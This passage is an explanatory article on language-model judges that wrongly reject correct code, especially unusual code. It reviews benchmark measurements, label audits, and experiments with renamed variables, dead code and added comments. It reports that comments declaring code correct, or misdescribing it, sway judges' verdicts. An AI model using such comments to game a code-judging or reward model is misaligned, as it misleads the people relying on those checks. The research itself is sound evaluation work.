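# False rejection of correct but unconventional code by language-model judges

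## What does it mean to reject correct but unconventional code?

Developers and researchers now use large language models as judges of code. A judge receives a task and a program and decides whether the program is correct for the task, usually without running anything. It can err by accepting a program that has a bug or by rejecting one that works. The second error is a false rejection. Many people suspect that judges make this error most often on unconventional code, meaning programs that meet the requirement but differ from the usual solution in algorithm, style, density or language.

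A small task makes the idea concrete. Write a Python function `is_power_of_two(n)` that returns `True` when the integer n is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and `False` for every other integer. The plain solution keeps halving the number:

```python
def is_power_of_two(n):
    if n < 1:
        return False
    while n % 2 == 0:
        n //= 2
    return n == 1
```

Someone used to thinking in binary might write one line instead:

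```python
def is_power_of_two(n):
    return n > 0 and n & (n-1) == 0
```

A power of two has a single 1 in its binary form. Subtracting one turns that 1 into a 0 and every 0 to its right into a 1, so 8 (1000) becomes 7 (0111). The operator `&` keeps only the 1s that two numbers have in the same position, and 8 and 7 have none, so the result is 0. Any other positive number has another 1 further left, which the subtraction leaves unchanged, so 12 (1100) and 11 (1011) share their leading 1. The condition `n > 0` excludes 0, which would otherwise pass. *Bit Twiddling Hacks* (Anderson, 1997) points out this flaw in the C version of the trick. Both functions meet the requirement, so a judge that calls either one wrong makes a false rejection.

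### What a judge sees and returns

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge's input as a single prompt containing the programming task, the response under evaluation, and an instruction to act as judge. In that study, general-purpose models also write their own reference answer first and compare the candidates with it. In one condition tested in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), the judge also sees what the program returned on the examples printed in the requirement, next to the expected values.

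Judges also differ in what they are asked to output. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) compares several prompts, two of which matter most. The verdict-only prompt asks only for yes or no. The explain-and-fix prompt asks for yes or no and then, if the answer is no, for a justification and a repaired program. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a benchmark of hardware designs, asks for a verdict of correct, buggy or abstain, along with a confidence and a short reason. Other judges give a score, say from one to five, which becomes a verdict only once somebody picks a cut-off. Still others choose the better of two programs. This format cannot record a false rejection, because the judge must prefer one program whatever it thinks of the other.

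One reason to ask a model to judge a program instead of running it is that there is often nothing to check the program's output against. Jin and Chen note that many real code reviews come without thorough tests or a formal specification, so the reviewer has only the code and a description in ordinary language. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case for judges that need neither tests nor a reference solution. Running programs also takes effort and resources. Jiang and colleagues note that execution environments are hard to maintain for large numbers of candidate programs, and Mahmud notes that simulating a hardware design is resource-intensive, so a quick review might come first.

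Judges can also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model writes programs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write programs like those that scored well. The model being trained is called the policy, and is treated as a probability distribution over the programs it may write. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) counts language-model judges among the imperfect checkers that such training relies on, particularly in coding, where tests are sparse and a task has many correct solutions.

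### Counting the errors

Suppose a judge reads 200 programs, 120 of them correct and 80 wrong. The counts are made up.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 96 | 24 (false rejections) | 120 |
| Wrong program | 8 (false acceptances) | 72 | 80 |

The false rejection rate is the share of correct programs that the judge rejects, here 24 of 120, or 20%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that it accepts, here 8 of 80, or 10%. A program's row depends on its label, which is the benchmark's record of whether the program is correct. Labels usually come from tests, which can miss faults.

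Youden's J is the acceptance rate for correct programs minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones, here 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. Rad and colleagues, who credit the index to a 1950 paper by Youden, explain that a perfect checker has J = 1, a checker no better than chance has J = 0, and a negative J means that the checker accepts wrong programs more readily than correct ones. A judge that rejects everything never accepts a wrong program, but its J is 0 because it never accepts a correct one either. J doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes more often. A judge with 5% false rejection and 25% false acceptance also scores 0.70, but it rejects fewer correct programs and accepts more wrong ones than the judge here.

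These figures don't depend on how many of the programs are wrong, but the share of rejections that a developer finds to be false does. In the table, 24 of 96 rejections are false, or one in four. Farrag works out expected outcomes for 100 submissions of which 10 are buggy. With that mix and the rates above, the same judge would falsely reject 18 correct programs and catch 9 bugs, so two in three of its rejections would be false.

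Papers use different names for the same error, which makes their results easy to misread when compared. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive class, so they call a false rejection a "false negative". Crupi and colleagues (2025) do the same in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. Mahmud treats buggy code as positive, much as a medical test treats disease, so a false rejection is a false positive, or false alarm. Mahmud avoids the confusion by reporting rates of false acceptance and false rejection by name. A reader who takes a "false positive rate" from one paper to another may mistake the share of missed bugs for the share of false alarms. Youden's J is the same under both conventions. With buggy code as the positive class, the table gives 0.90 − 0.20, which is again 0.70.

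An overall rate can also conceal the very thing at issue. Split the 200 programs into conventional and unconventional ones, still with invented counts:

| | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 88 of 100 | 0 of 60 | 0.88 |
| Unconventional | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 |
| All | 96 of 120 | 8 of 80 | 0.70 |

This judge wrongly rejects 12% of conventional programs and 60% of unconventional ones, and its verdict on the unconventional ones gives no information about whether they are correct. The error is systematic, meaning that it depends on a property of the program rather than on chance. Detecting it requires measuring the two groups separately, which most benchmarks do not do. Jin and Chen's correct programs are the canonical solutions of well-known benchmarks, and Mahmud's are the reference modules that came with the tasks. A false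 rejection rate from such data mainly describes how judges treat conventional code.

### Correct code and good code

Jiang and colleagues separate judging functionality, which is whether the code does the job, from judging quality, which includes readability and style. A reviewer may reasonably dislike the one-line power-of-two test because it is cryptic to a beginner and many programmers would want another pair of parentheses. Those complaints could justify sending the code back if the reviewer is deciding whether to merge it into a shared project. But the function still meets the requirement, so a judge asked only about that is wrong to answer "no".

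Judges sometimes mark down working code over non-functional concerns. Crupi and colleagues found such cases, though these were among the less frequent causes of false rejection. In their explain-and-fix prompt, Jin and Chen tell the judge to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints. When they sorted the reasons judges gave, they used one category for complaints about readability and another for complaints about speed when the requirement didn't mention it.

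A task's requirements can make style or speed part of correctness. If the task had said "without using a loop", the halving function would be incorrect. If it had set a time limit, a slow algorithm could be incorrect too. Without `n > 0 and`, the one-line function returns `True` for 0, so a judge should reject it under the task as stated. If the task had promised that n is always positive, the shorter function would be correct and the same verdict would be a false rejection.

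### Four ways of being unconventional

The first way is to use an unexpected algorithm. Replacing the halving loop with the bit test changes why the function works, and a judge has to find the new reason or take the method on trust. A program could also count the 1s in the number's binary form, since a positive integer is a power of two exactly when that form contains a single 1. Anderson lists several methods for counting them. Suspicion of an unexpected algorithm is sometimes justified, because it can be wrong. A function that checks whether `math.log2(n)` is a whole number works on small inputs but accepts 2<sup>60</sup> + 1 because of rounding.

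Style is what a programmer can vary while keeping the method, such as names, comments, layout and optional brackets. mathspp's *Check if a number is a power of 2*, a short Python lesson, prints the bit test as `n > 0 and (n & (n - 1)) == 0`. Removing the outer brackets doesn't change what it computes. To test the effect of style, Moon and colleagues made changes such as replacing variable names with random letters or adding functions that the program never calls, on the principle that these should not change a verdict about correctness.

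Density is a matter of how much meaning the text packs into how little space, or how well it hides that meaning. A terse version of the function is

```python
is_power_of_two=lambda n:n&n-1==0<n
```

which relies on Python's chained comparisons: it asks whether `n&n-1` equals 0 and 0 is less than n. An obfuscated version need not be short. It is hard to read on purpose:

```python
def is_power_of_two(items):
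    tax = items ^ ~-items
    return [False, tax + 1 == items << 1][items > 0]
```

The names are shopping terms, `~-items` is a roundabout way to write `items - 1`, and the last line selects the result from a two-element list. For an input of 8, `tax` is 15, and 15 + 1 equals 2 × 8. For 12, `tax` is 7, and 7 + 1 does not equal 2 × 12. The function is correct for every integer, but few human readers would see that at a glance.

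Finally, code can follow every convention of its language and still be unusual for a judge that was trained on little code in that language. For example, the modules in Mahmud's benchmark are written in Verilog, which describes circuits, and judging them requires rules about clocks and bit widths that Python does not have.

These differences call for different experiments. Renaming a variable or removing spaces is a behaviour-preserving rewrite, which changes a program's text but not what it computes. An experimenter can show a judge the original and the rewrite, and if the verdict changes by more than chance would explain, the change in text must be the cause. A new algorithm or language changes more than the program's appearance. The judge may reject the bit test more often than the loop because the bit test is unfamiliar or because it is harder to reason about, and rejection rates alone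 don't show which explanation is right.

Whether code is "usual" also depends on the population of programs it is compared with. The bit test has been in Anderson's collection for decades, and many experienced programmers would find it more natural than the loop. Researchers who study unconventional code therefore have to state what they count as conventional.

### Right in Python, wrong in C

The missing brackets in the one-line function can lead a judge to reject correct code with a competent-looking argument. Whether the code works without them depends on operator precedence, the rule that decides which operation in an expression happens first. According to the *Expressions* chapter of the Python documentation, comparisons such as `==` rank below all arithmetic and bitwise operations, "unlike C". Python therefore computes `n & (n-1)` first and compares the result with 0, as the author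 intended.

In C, by contrast, `==` binds more tightly than `&`, according to the precedence table at iso-9899.info, so `n & (n-1) == 0` means `n & ((n-1) == 0)`. The comparison gives 1 when n is 1 and 0 otherwise, so the test succeeds for n = 1 but fails for 2, 4, 8 and every other power of two. The terse version, `n&n-1==0<n`, is false in C for every n.

C's precedence rule for `&` is left over from an early version of the language. In *Operator precedence*, Ritchie (1982), who designed C, explains that early C used `&` both for combining bits and for joining conditions, so programmers wrote tests like `a==b & c==d`. When C gained the separate operator `&&`, Ritchie kept the precedence of `&` unchanged to avoid breaking existing programs, though he later thought it would have been better to change it. The rule has confused programmers ever since. Karl (1989), writing on Usenet, describes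 a friend who lost five hours to it and quotes the standard textbook's warning that such tests "must be fully parenthesized". Programmers also make the opposite mistake. In the Python mailing-list thread *Operator precedence problem*, one programmer asserts that Python shares C's rule, and another corrects the claim by citing the manual.

A judge might mistakenly apply the C rule to the Python function. For n = 8, it would find that 7 does not equal 0, conclude that the function returns a false value, and reject the code. Its explanation would name a line and give an input, and each step would follow from the one before, but the premise would be wrong because the rule belongs to C. This example is invented, but Mahmud documents a real case of the same type, in which a model rejected a correct Verilog module after misapplying the language's rule about bit widths. Calling the Python function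 with 8 would expose the mistake, but a judge that works from the text alone doesn't run the code.

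## How often do judges reject correct code of any kind?

A judge that rejects 20% of correct unconventional programs may be biased against them, or it may reject 20% of all correct programs. Telling these apart requires a baseline, the false rejection rate for conventional code. Jin and Chen measured rates averaging 42% or 61%, depending on the prompt. In November 2026 Farrag repeated the experiment with newer models and found averages between 4% and 20%, depending on the prompt and the labels used. Both studies used benchmark reference solutions or translations of them as the correct programs, so these figures are baselines for conventional code.

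### Jin and Chen's measurement

For each written requirement, Jin and Chen paired the benchmark's own (canonical) solution with a buggy program. The tasks came from three public collections of short Python problems. HumanEval supplied 164 pairs, with a bug planted in each buggy program. Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) supplied 533. Some of its buggy programs existed only as fragments, which Jin and Chen completed with the rest of the canonical solution. QuixBugs, a set of algorithms that each have a known bug and a known fix, supplied 40.

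GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B each judged every program under the verdict-only prompt, the explain-and-fix prompt, and a third prompt that asks for a verdict and a short explanation but no repair.

Farrag calculated from the published results that, averaged over models and benchmarks, the false rejection rate was 41.9% with the verdict-only prompt and 60.7% with the explain-and-fix prompt. The rate for the third prompt was about halfway between. The effect of the prompt varied widely between models. On MBPP, switching from the shortest prompt to the longest raised GPT-4o's false rejection rate from 35.9% to 87.9%, but Claude's only from 58.5% to 62.3%. Asking for more did not always make a judge stricter. When Mistral had to explain its verdicts on HumanEval, it rejected slightly fewer correct programs (31.1% instead of 35.9%) and accepted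 twice as many buggy ones.

On average, the longer prompt caught more bugs, lowering false acceptance from 11.5% to 7.9%, but it raised false rejection by 18.8 points. Youden's J, calculated from the averages, fell from 0.47 to 0.31, so the verdicts became less informative as well as harsher.

There are two reasons for caution about the exact numbers. First, Claude's false rejection rate on HumanEval under the explain-and-fix prompt is 36.0% in one of the paper's tables and 46.0% in another, although the condition should be the same. Second, and more seriously, Jin and Chen themselves point out that the design assumes the canonical programs meet their requirements.

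### The same programs, newer judges

Farrag reused the original programs, the prompts and the code that extracts the verdict from each answer. The judges were six models from six companies: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, and the Flash versions of GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6, Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1. Farrag also added Java translations of the HumanEval programs and scored the answers against three versions of the labels.

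| Judges and labels | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| The same six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| The same six models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The explain-and-fix prompt still increased false rejection, but by less than before. On the audited labels, it raised the rate by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7), and the estimate was positive for each of the six judges. On the adjudicated labels, the rise was 2.2 points. The relative effect changed little. With the original scoring, the prompt multiplied false rejections by 1.37 for the new judges and by 1.45 for the old ones. The same multiplier adds fewer percentage points when a judge rarely rejects correct code.

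The new judges also accepted only about 1% of the audited buggy programs under either prompt, so the longer explain-and-fix prompt could hardly improve detection. If 10 of 100 submissions are buggy, the adjudicated rates imply that either prompt would catch 9.9 of them. The verdict-only prompt would also reject 3.3 of the 90 correct programs. The explain-and-fix prompt would reject 5.3, so about a third of its rejections would be false.

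Individual judges differ far more than the two prompts do. On the audited labels their false rejection rates were:

| Judge | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 18.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 18.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.4% |

A study of unusual code therefore needs a baseline rejection rate for each judge it uses. A 15% rejection rate on correct obfuscated programs would indicate a large penalty for obfuscation if the judge were GLM 5.3 Flash, but no penalty if it were GPT-6 Luna.

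A rejection can also be due to chance, because models do not always give the same answer twice. Some of Farrag's requests happened to run twice, and only 2.6% of those verdicts changed overall, but 28 of the 167 rejections of correct programs that were rerun became acceptances. If a judge accepts a rejected program after someone rewrites it in a plainer style, that alone doesn't show that the rewrite helped, because roughly one in six rejections would have gone away without it.

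### How Farrag checked the labels

The 533 MBPP pairs cover only 91 requirements because the released data match each canonical program with about six buggy variants. A single wrong label on a canonical program can therefore count about six times against the same judge.

Farrag then looked at the tests behind the labels. Each MBPP test in the release defines a function that contains three assertions, which are conditions that must hold for the test to pass. Nothing ever calls that function. For the power-of-two task, a test of this kind would look as follows:

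```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(8) == True
    assert candidate(12) == False
    assert candidate(1) == True
```

Running this file defines `check` without calling it, so Python never evaluates the three conditions. Every function that loads without an error therefore passes, including one that always returns `False`. All 533 canonical programs and 252 of the buggy ones passed this way. Once the assertions ran, 507 canonical programs and none of the buggy ones passed.

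Seventeen canonical HumanEval programs and eight canonical MBPP programs then failed the stronger tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions of the two benchmarks that try many more inputs. Those eight MBPP programs appear 46 times in the released pairs. Of the 528 distinct buggy MBPP variants, 277 did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompts tell the judge to ignore. When Farrag restored the indentation, 28 of them were identical to a canonical program with no known defect. A judge that followed its instructions and accepted one of these 28 was marked as making a false acceptance.

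Farrag removed every program whose label the tests contradicted or could not confirm, leaving 424 correct and 612 buggy programs, including Java translations. The audited rates in the table come from this set.

Of the 424 programs, 79 (nearly one in five) still had a confirmed defect. Farrag found these defects by searching for counterexamples, meaning inputs that the requirement allows but on which the program returns a wrong answer. Some counterexamples came from automatically generated inputs, and others from a systematic check of all 135 audited canonical programs that at least one judge had rejected under the explain-and-fix prompt.

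In one MBPP task, the program receives a number and must return the smallest n whose factorial, n!, is a multiple of it. For an input of 7 the answer is 7, because no smaller factorial contains the factor 7, but the canonical program returns 6. It passed the audit because the test contained the same mistake. The task's example gives 4 for an input of 5, although 4! is 24, which is not a multiple of 5. A judge that rejected this program had applied the requirement correctly, but the original scoring counted the verdict as an error.

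The systematic check alone added 39 defective programs, of which 28 were Java translations. Many of these had faults that come from how Java works. An ordinary Java integer has 32 bits, so a sum above 2,147,483,647 wraps round to a negative number, whereas a Python integer grows to fit. Similarly, `-3 % 2` equals 1 in Python and −1 in Java, so a test for odd numbers written as `n % 2 == 1` works in Python but fails in Java for every negative odd number. In 29 of the 39 cases, a judge that rejected the program had named the defect.

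On the audited labels, with the verdict-only prompt, the judges rejected 14.5% of the Java programs and 5.5% of the Python programs for the same HumanEval tasks. Some of this gap arose because the judges correctly found these faults in Java programs that had been mislabeled as correct, so the whole gap should not be read as bias against Java.

How much the rate falls depends partly on what counts as a defect. In 29 programs, the only fault Farrag found occurs at a numeric limit, such as an overflow on very large inputs. Many programmers would call these programs correct for practical purposes. Counting them as correct raises the adjudicated rates from 3.7% to 5.0% for the verdict-only prompt and from 5.9% to 8.7% for the explain-and-fix prompt.

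The search for defects was also biased, because Farrag looked mainly in programs that judges had rejected, and finding defects there can only lower the false rejection rate. Suppose a judge rejects 10 of 100 programs labelled correct, and 6 of the 10 prove defective. The rate drops from 10% to 4 in 94, or 4.3%. If another 10 defective programs sit undiscovered among the 90 that the judge accepted, the true rate is 4 in 84, or 4.8%. This bias makes the adjudicated rates too low, though probably not by much. Programs with ambiguous requirements have the opposite effect, because they stayed in the correct class and rejecting one still counted as false. Farrag treats the audited rates as the main result and uses the adjudicated ones to check how sensitive that result is to the labels.

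### Newer models or better labels?

Labels cannot explain the drop from 60.7% to 20.3%, since both figures rest on the same released programs, labels and scoring. Better models are the obvious explanation, but the drop could also reflect Farrag's different system prompt and use of the providers' default randomness settings, where the original study had set randomness to its minimum.

The judges are the same at 20.3% and 5.9%, and the drop comes mostly from the change in labels, although the audited count also includes the Java programs and uses a slightly stricter reading of the verdicts. The change of models lowered the explain-and-fix rate by more percentage points, but each change cut it to roughly a third of its previous value.

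Even if we apply the second division to the original study, its older models must have rejected a great deal of sound code. The audit set aside 35 of the 295 distinct Python reference programs, and the later search discredited at most 51 more. Together these make up under 30% of the distinct programs, while Jin and Chen's judges rejected 60.7% of the programs labelled correct. The comparison is rough because some MBPP programs are repeated.

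In Farrag's study, the rejection rate also seemed to depend on the choice of model. With the audited labels and the explain-and-fix prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs, while the smaller Claude Haiku rejected 18.6%. Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, and Qwen 3.8 Flash rejected 18.4%. One possible cause is that recent models reason at length before they answer. Jiang and colleagues found that such models are clearly better at the related task of picking the correct program out of two. In their tests, even Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, beat much larger models trained specifically as judges.

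However, a strong model does not guarantee a low rejection rate. In an exploratory test, Farrag gave the HumanEval programs to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which ran GPT-6.2 Astra and was allowed to execute code. Codex accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 audited correct ones, or 18.2%. Some of those rejections may have been justified, since the count relies on the audited labels, which could be wrong.

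### What weak labels would do to a study of unusual code

Researchers who want unusual but correct programs usually collect candidates and keep those that pass the benchmark's tests. For 60 of the 91 MBPP tasks, the strongest tests Farrag could use were three assertions. The logarithm version of the power-of-two function, which fails only on very large numbers, would pass any three tests on small numbers.

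This matters more for unusual programs than for ordinary ones if the unusual ones contain more hidden faults, which is plausible when few people have used or read them. Take a judge with no bias at all. It rejects 5% of correct programs, whatever their style, and every wrong one. Give it 100 conventional programs that pass the tests and are all correct, and it rejects 5. Now give it 100 unconventional programs that also pass the tests, of which 20 are secretly wrong. It rejects those 20 and 4 of the other 80. The researcher records false rejection rates of 5% and 24% and reports a penalty of 19 points for unusual code, where the true penalty is zero. (The numbers are invented.)

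Tests in benchmarks other than MBPP can be unreliable too. Before using CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Java and 230 Python tasks, Crupi and colleagues checked whether its tests could be trusted. For 59 tasks, the reference solution failed its own tests. For nine Java tasks, a function with an empty body passed, and for another 18 tasks, a function that only returned a fixed value such as `null` or 0 passed. Tests for larger programs have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a patch (a proposed change to a project's code) resolves a real bug report from an open-source project. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that of 14,446 patches by AI agents that had passed the benchmark's tests, 2,682 (18.6%) failed a strengthened set.

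Passing a few tests is weak evidence that an unusual program is correct. Showing that judges penalise correct but unusual programs requires stronger tests, ideally including the inputs that the judge flagged.

### Judges that accept too much

On short functions, current judges reject more correct programs than they accept buggy ones. On some other tasks, they accept more buggy programs than they reject correct ones. In Crupi and colleagues' study of older models, the best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the wrong implementations. Despite this leniency towards wrong code, the judges still underrated correct functions written by humans.

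AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports a more extreme case. It tested 14 models on feedback about 366 buggy programs written by high-school students. The models recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This evidence is indirect because the models judged comments about code, not the code itself.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, offers a closer comparison using patches to real projects. Li collected the patches that 35 coding agents had produced for 250 SWE-bench issues and showed three judges the project's name, the issue and the patch. The judges could not run anything. The median false acceptance rate across agents reached 66% for two of the judges. The rate was higher for stronger agents, whose failed patches were harder to tell from good ones.

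Shen and colleagues gave their judges much more to work with, letting them read the whole repository and run tests. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reviewed 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework. Each model worked at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much it does before it answers. All but a few of the wrong patches had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests but failed the stronger ones, so their errors were easy to miss.

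| Study | Judge | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li (medians over 35 agents) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.6% | 65.7% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 13.1% | 66.0% |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 22.2% | 40.0% |
| Shen and colleagues (range over effort) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 45–67% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6–9% | 49–65% |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6–20% | 51–78% |

Haiku 5.5 also served as a judge in Farrag's study, where it rejected between 11% and 19% of audited correct functions. Its false rejection rate on Django patches is similar. The false acceptance rate differs much more between the two settings. It was about 1% for Farrag's judges as a group and more than half for Haiku on the patches. Whether a judge appears strict or lenient on one benchmark therefore depends as much on how hard the faults in the wrong programs are to detect as on the judge.

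Here too, the labels for both correct and wrong patches are open to question. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels against written rules and changed 11. Language models then reviewed the disputed verdicts. They classified 18 of the 27 false rejections as pointing to a real defect that is also in the project's official fix, and 32 of the 55 wrong patches as failing a test that may require more than the issue does. Some of the false acceptances may therefore be defensible too. With only 35 correct patches, each false rejection changes a judge's false rejection rate by almost three percentage points, so the differences between the judges with the lowest rates mean little.

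The same model can go from too lenient to too strict on the same patches when its input changes. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) first showed judges only the issue and the patch. The judges rejected almost no acceptable patches but missed most of the defects; GPT-4.1 caught 27%. The researchers then added an organised summary of the changed code, the requirements and any work that might be missing, without checking whether that work was actually missing. With the summary, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defects but rejected 86% of the acceptable patches. The rejection rate is based on only 21 acceptable patches, but its rise from nearly 0% to 86% is far larger than any difference between prompts or models in Farrag's data.

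## Does the verdict change when only the way the code is written changes?

The cleanest way to test whether judges penalise style is to rewrite code without changing its behaviour. Moon et al. and Crupi et al. both did this for correctness verdicts, using judges that are now several generations old. The verdicts changed, but not in the pattern a simple bias against odd-looking code would produce. Random variable names made most judges more likely to accept a program, whether or not it worked. Comments that misdescribed the program made them much more likely to reject it.

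### Six changes to the same programs

Moon and colleagues took their programs from CodeNet, a public collection of code submitted to programming contests. For each of C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, they picked 200 beginner-level problems. Each problem came with one correct submission and one that ran but gave a wrong answer. They deleted the comments and then made six altered versions of every program.

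Four of the alterations only add comments, which declare the code correct, attribute it to an expert or to a novice, or misdescribe what it does. The other two change the code itself. One replaces every variable name with 24 random letters, and the other inserts a function that the program never calls.

The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each wrote out its reasoning and then answered "correct" or "incorrect". For two of them, the results on Python were:

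| Version of the program | GPT-4o: correct accepted | GPT-4o: wrong caught | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: wrong caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84.7% | 63.1% | 64.2% | 80.7% |
| Random variable names | 87.3% | 55.4% | 73.0% | 69.0% |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 67.2% | 60.7% | 80.2% |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% | 82.8% | 65.3% |
| Comment: an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 60.8% | 63.2% | 81.3% |
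| Comment: a novice wrote it | 79.6% | 71.0% | 53.2% | 86.8% |
| Comments that misdescribe it | 60.5% | 82.5% | 48.7% | 85.5% |

Only the random names and the unused function make the code itself unconventional. Anyone can add a comment to an ordinary program, so the other four rows show how easily something other than the code can sway a judge.

### Random names made most judges more lenient

When random names replaced the original ones, Claude accepted 73.0% of the correct Python programs instead of 64.2%, so its false rejection rate fell by almost nine points, or about 18 programs in 200. It also caught fewer of the wrong programs, 69.0% instead of 80.7%, as one would expect if it had simply become less strict.

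Across the study's 30 pairings of six judges with five languages, random names raised the acceptance of correct code in 22, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in one. The judges caught fewer wrong programs in 27 of the 30. Many of the individual shifts are too small to mean much, since one percentage point is only two programs. The clearest exception to the rise in acceptance is Llama 3.1 8B on Go, where acceptance of correct code fell from 26.9% to 15.6%.

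Moon and colleagues suggest that a judge may take long names as a sign of sophistication. In a follow-up experiment with Gemini on Python code, they varied the length of the random names from one letter to 48. One-letter names made the judge harsher than the original names did. Names of two or more letters made it more lenient, increasingly so as they got longer.

Another possible explanation is that random names make the code harder to follow, so bugs are harder to find. A judge that finds no bug may then accept the program by default. One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. After the renaming, a judge accepted a wrong program that it had previously rejected, and its reasoning about the code was also wrong. When a comment vouching for the code caused the same mistake, the reasoning was sound and only the verdict was wrong.

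Either way, the result counts against the idea that judges reject whatever looks strange, since a program full of names like `zhVMfD` is clearly unconventional. The harsher treatment of one-letter names deserves more attention because terse code uses so many of them, but the evidence covers only one judge and one language.

### An unused function had mixed effects

In all five languages, adding an unused function to correct programs lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate by three to seven points and raised Gemini's by two to five. A study that used only one of these judges would have reported a consistent effect, with the direction depending on the judge.

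Adding more unused functions produced a clearer trend, at least for Gemini on Python. With eight added, the average correct program grew from 327 characters to 1,938. Gemini accepted 89.3% of correct programs, up from 79.7%, but caught only 46.7% of wrong ones, down from 63.5%. Moon and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effect of useless content from that of length. If length alone makes the judge more lenient, terse code would be at a disadvantage, but they did not test shortened programs.

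When Gemini was asked to write test cases and work through them before giving its verdict, random names still raised its acceptance of correct Python programs from 63.8% to 69.5%.

### Misleading comments caused the most false rejections

Comments that misdescribed the program raised the false rejection rate in all 30 pairings of judge and programming language, by 10 to 31 percentage points. GPT-4o's false rejection rate for Java rose from 13.5% to 40.2%.

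One program solves a puzzle about a group of people who travel through six cities by train, bus, taxi, plane and ship. Each vehicle has a limited capacity, and the program calculates the total time from the smallest capacity. The judge accepted the original program. When false comments were added, the judge repeated their false description in its reasoning and rejected the program on that basis. It also rejected the program when a comment attributed it to a novice, and again when it contained an unused function.

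The judges were instructed to assess whether the code did what the task described, so a comment that contradicted correct code was not grounds for rejecting it. A human reviewer might well object to such a comment, since either it or the code must be wrong. The comment about a novice is no reason to object, because an author's inexperience is no evidence about code that the judge can read. It still lowered Claude's acceptance of correct JavaScript from 67.2% to 48.4%.

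Misleading comments are rare in ordinary programs, but obfuscated programs can have variable names that mislead in a similar way. The version of the power-of-two function that names its variables `items` and `tax` looks as if it handles a purchase. Such names give a judge false information, while random letters give it none. Moon and colleagues did not test misleading names.

### Rewriting programs that GPT-4 had accepted

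Crupi and colleagues began with programs on which the judge had already been right. Eight models had written solutions to 374 Java and Python tasks from CoderEval, and the same eight then judged those solutions along with the human-written reference functions. From the correct functions, the researchers took 332 that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted. They gave each one a harmless rewrite, choosing the first of these that applied:

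| Rewrite | Java functions | Python functions |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or the reverse | 59 | 3 |
| Swap the two branches of an `if` | 45 | 23 |
| Swap two independent statements | 45 | 30 |
| Invert a true-or-false variable throughout | 0 | 2 |
| Rename a local variable to `var` | 42 | 23 |
| Insert code that has no effect | 45 | 15 |

They also made a buggy version of each function with a tool that introduces small random changes, and asked both models to judge the new versions.

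GPT-4 rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the rewritten Python functions. GPT-3.5 rejected 46% of the Java functions and 54% of the Python ones. These rates are high for such mild edits, most of which leave the code looking normal. A `while` loop with a manual counter is slightly unusual in Python, but swapping two independent statements doesn't make a program unconventional. The published percentages combine all six kinds of rewrite, so they don't show whether the more unusual ones caused more reversals.

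Chance may account for some of the reversals. Crupi and colleagues did not report showing the judges the same unaltered functions twice, which would have measured how often the verdict changes when the code does not. GPT-4 rejected 28% of all the Java functions that passed their tests, and 21% of rewrites of functions it had already accepted. For Python the figures were 54% and 36%. These rates suggest that chance played a part, because a consistent judge should reject a much smaller share of programs from a group it has just approved. The verdicts were not purely random, however, since both judges rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions.

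The test could also detect only changes from acceptance to rejection, because all the functions started out accepted. A judge might accept 72 of 100 correct programs and then, after a rewrite, reject 15 of those 72 and accept 15 of the other 28. Its false rejection rate would still be 28%, but a researcher who had followed only the 72 would report that the rewrite caused 21% of them to be rejected. Moon and colleagues avoided this problem by altering every correct program, including those the judge had rejected, and most of their changes to the code produced much smaller net shifts.

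The rewrite test shows that these judges' verdicts on individual programs were fragile, but not that the rewritten programs were at a disadvantage because of their style.

### Do judges underrate code written by people?

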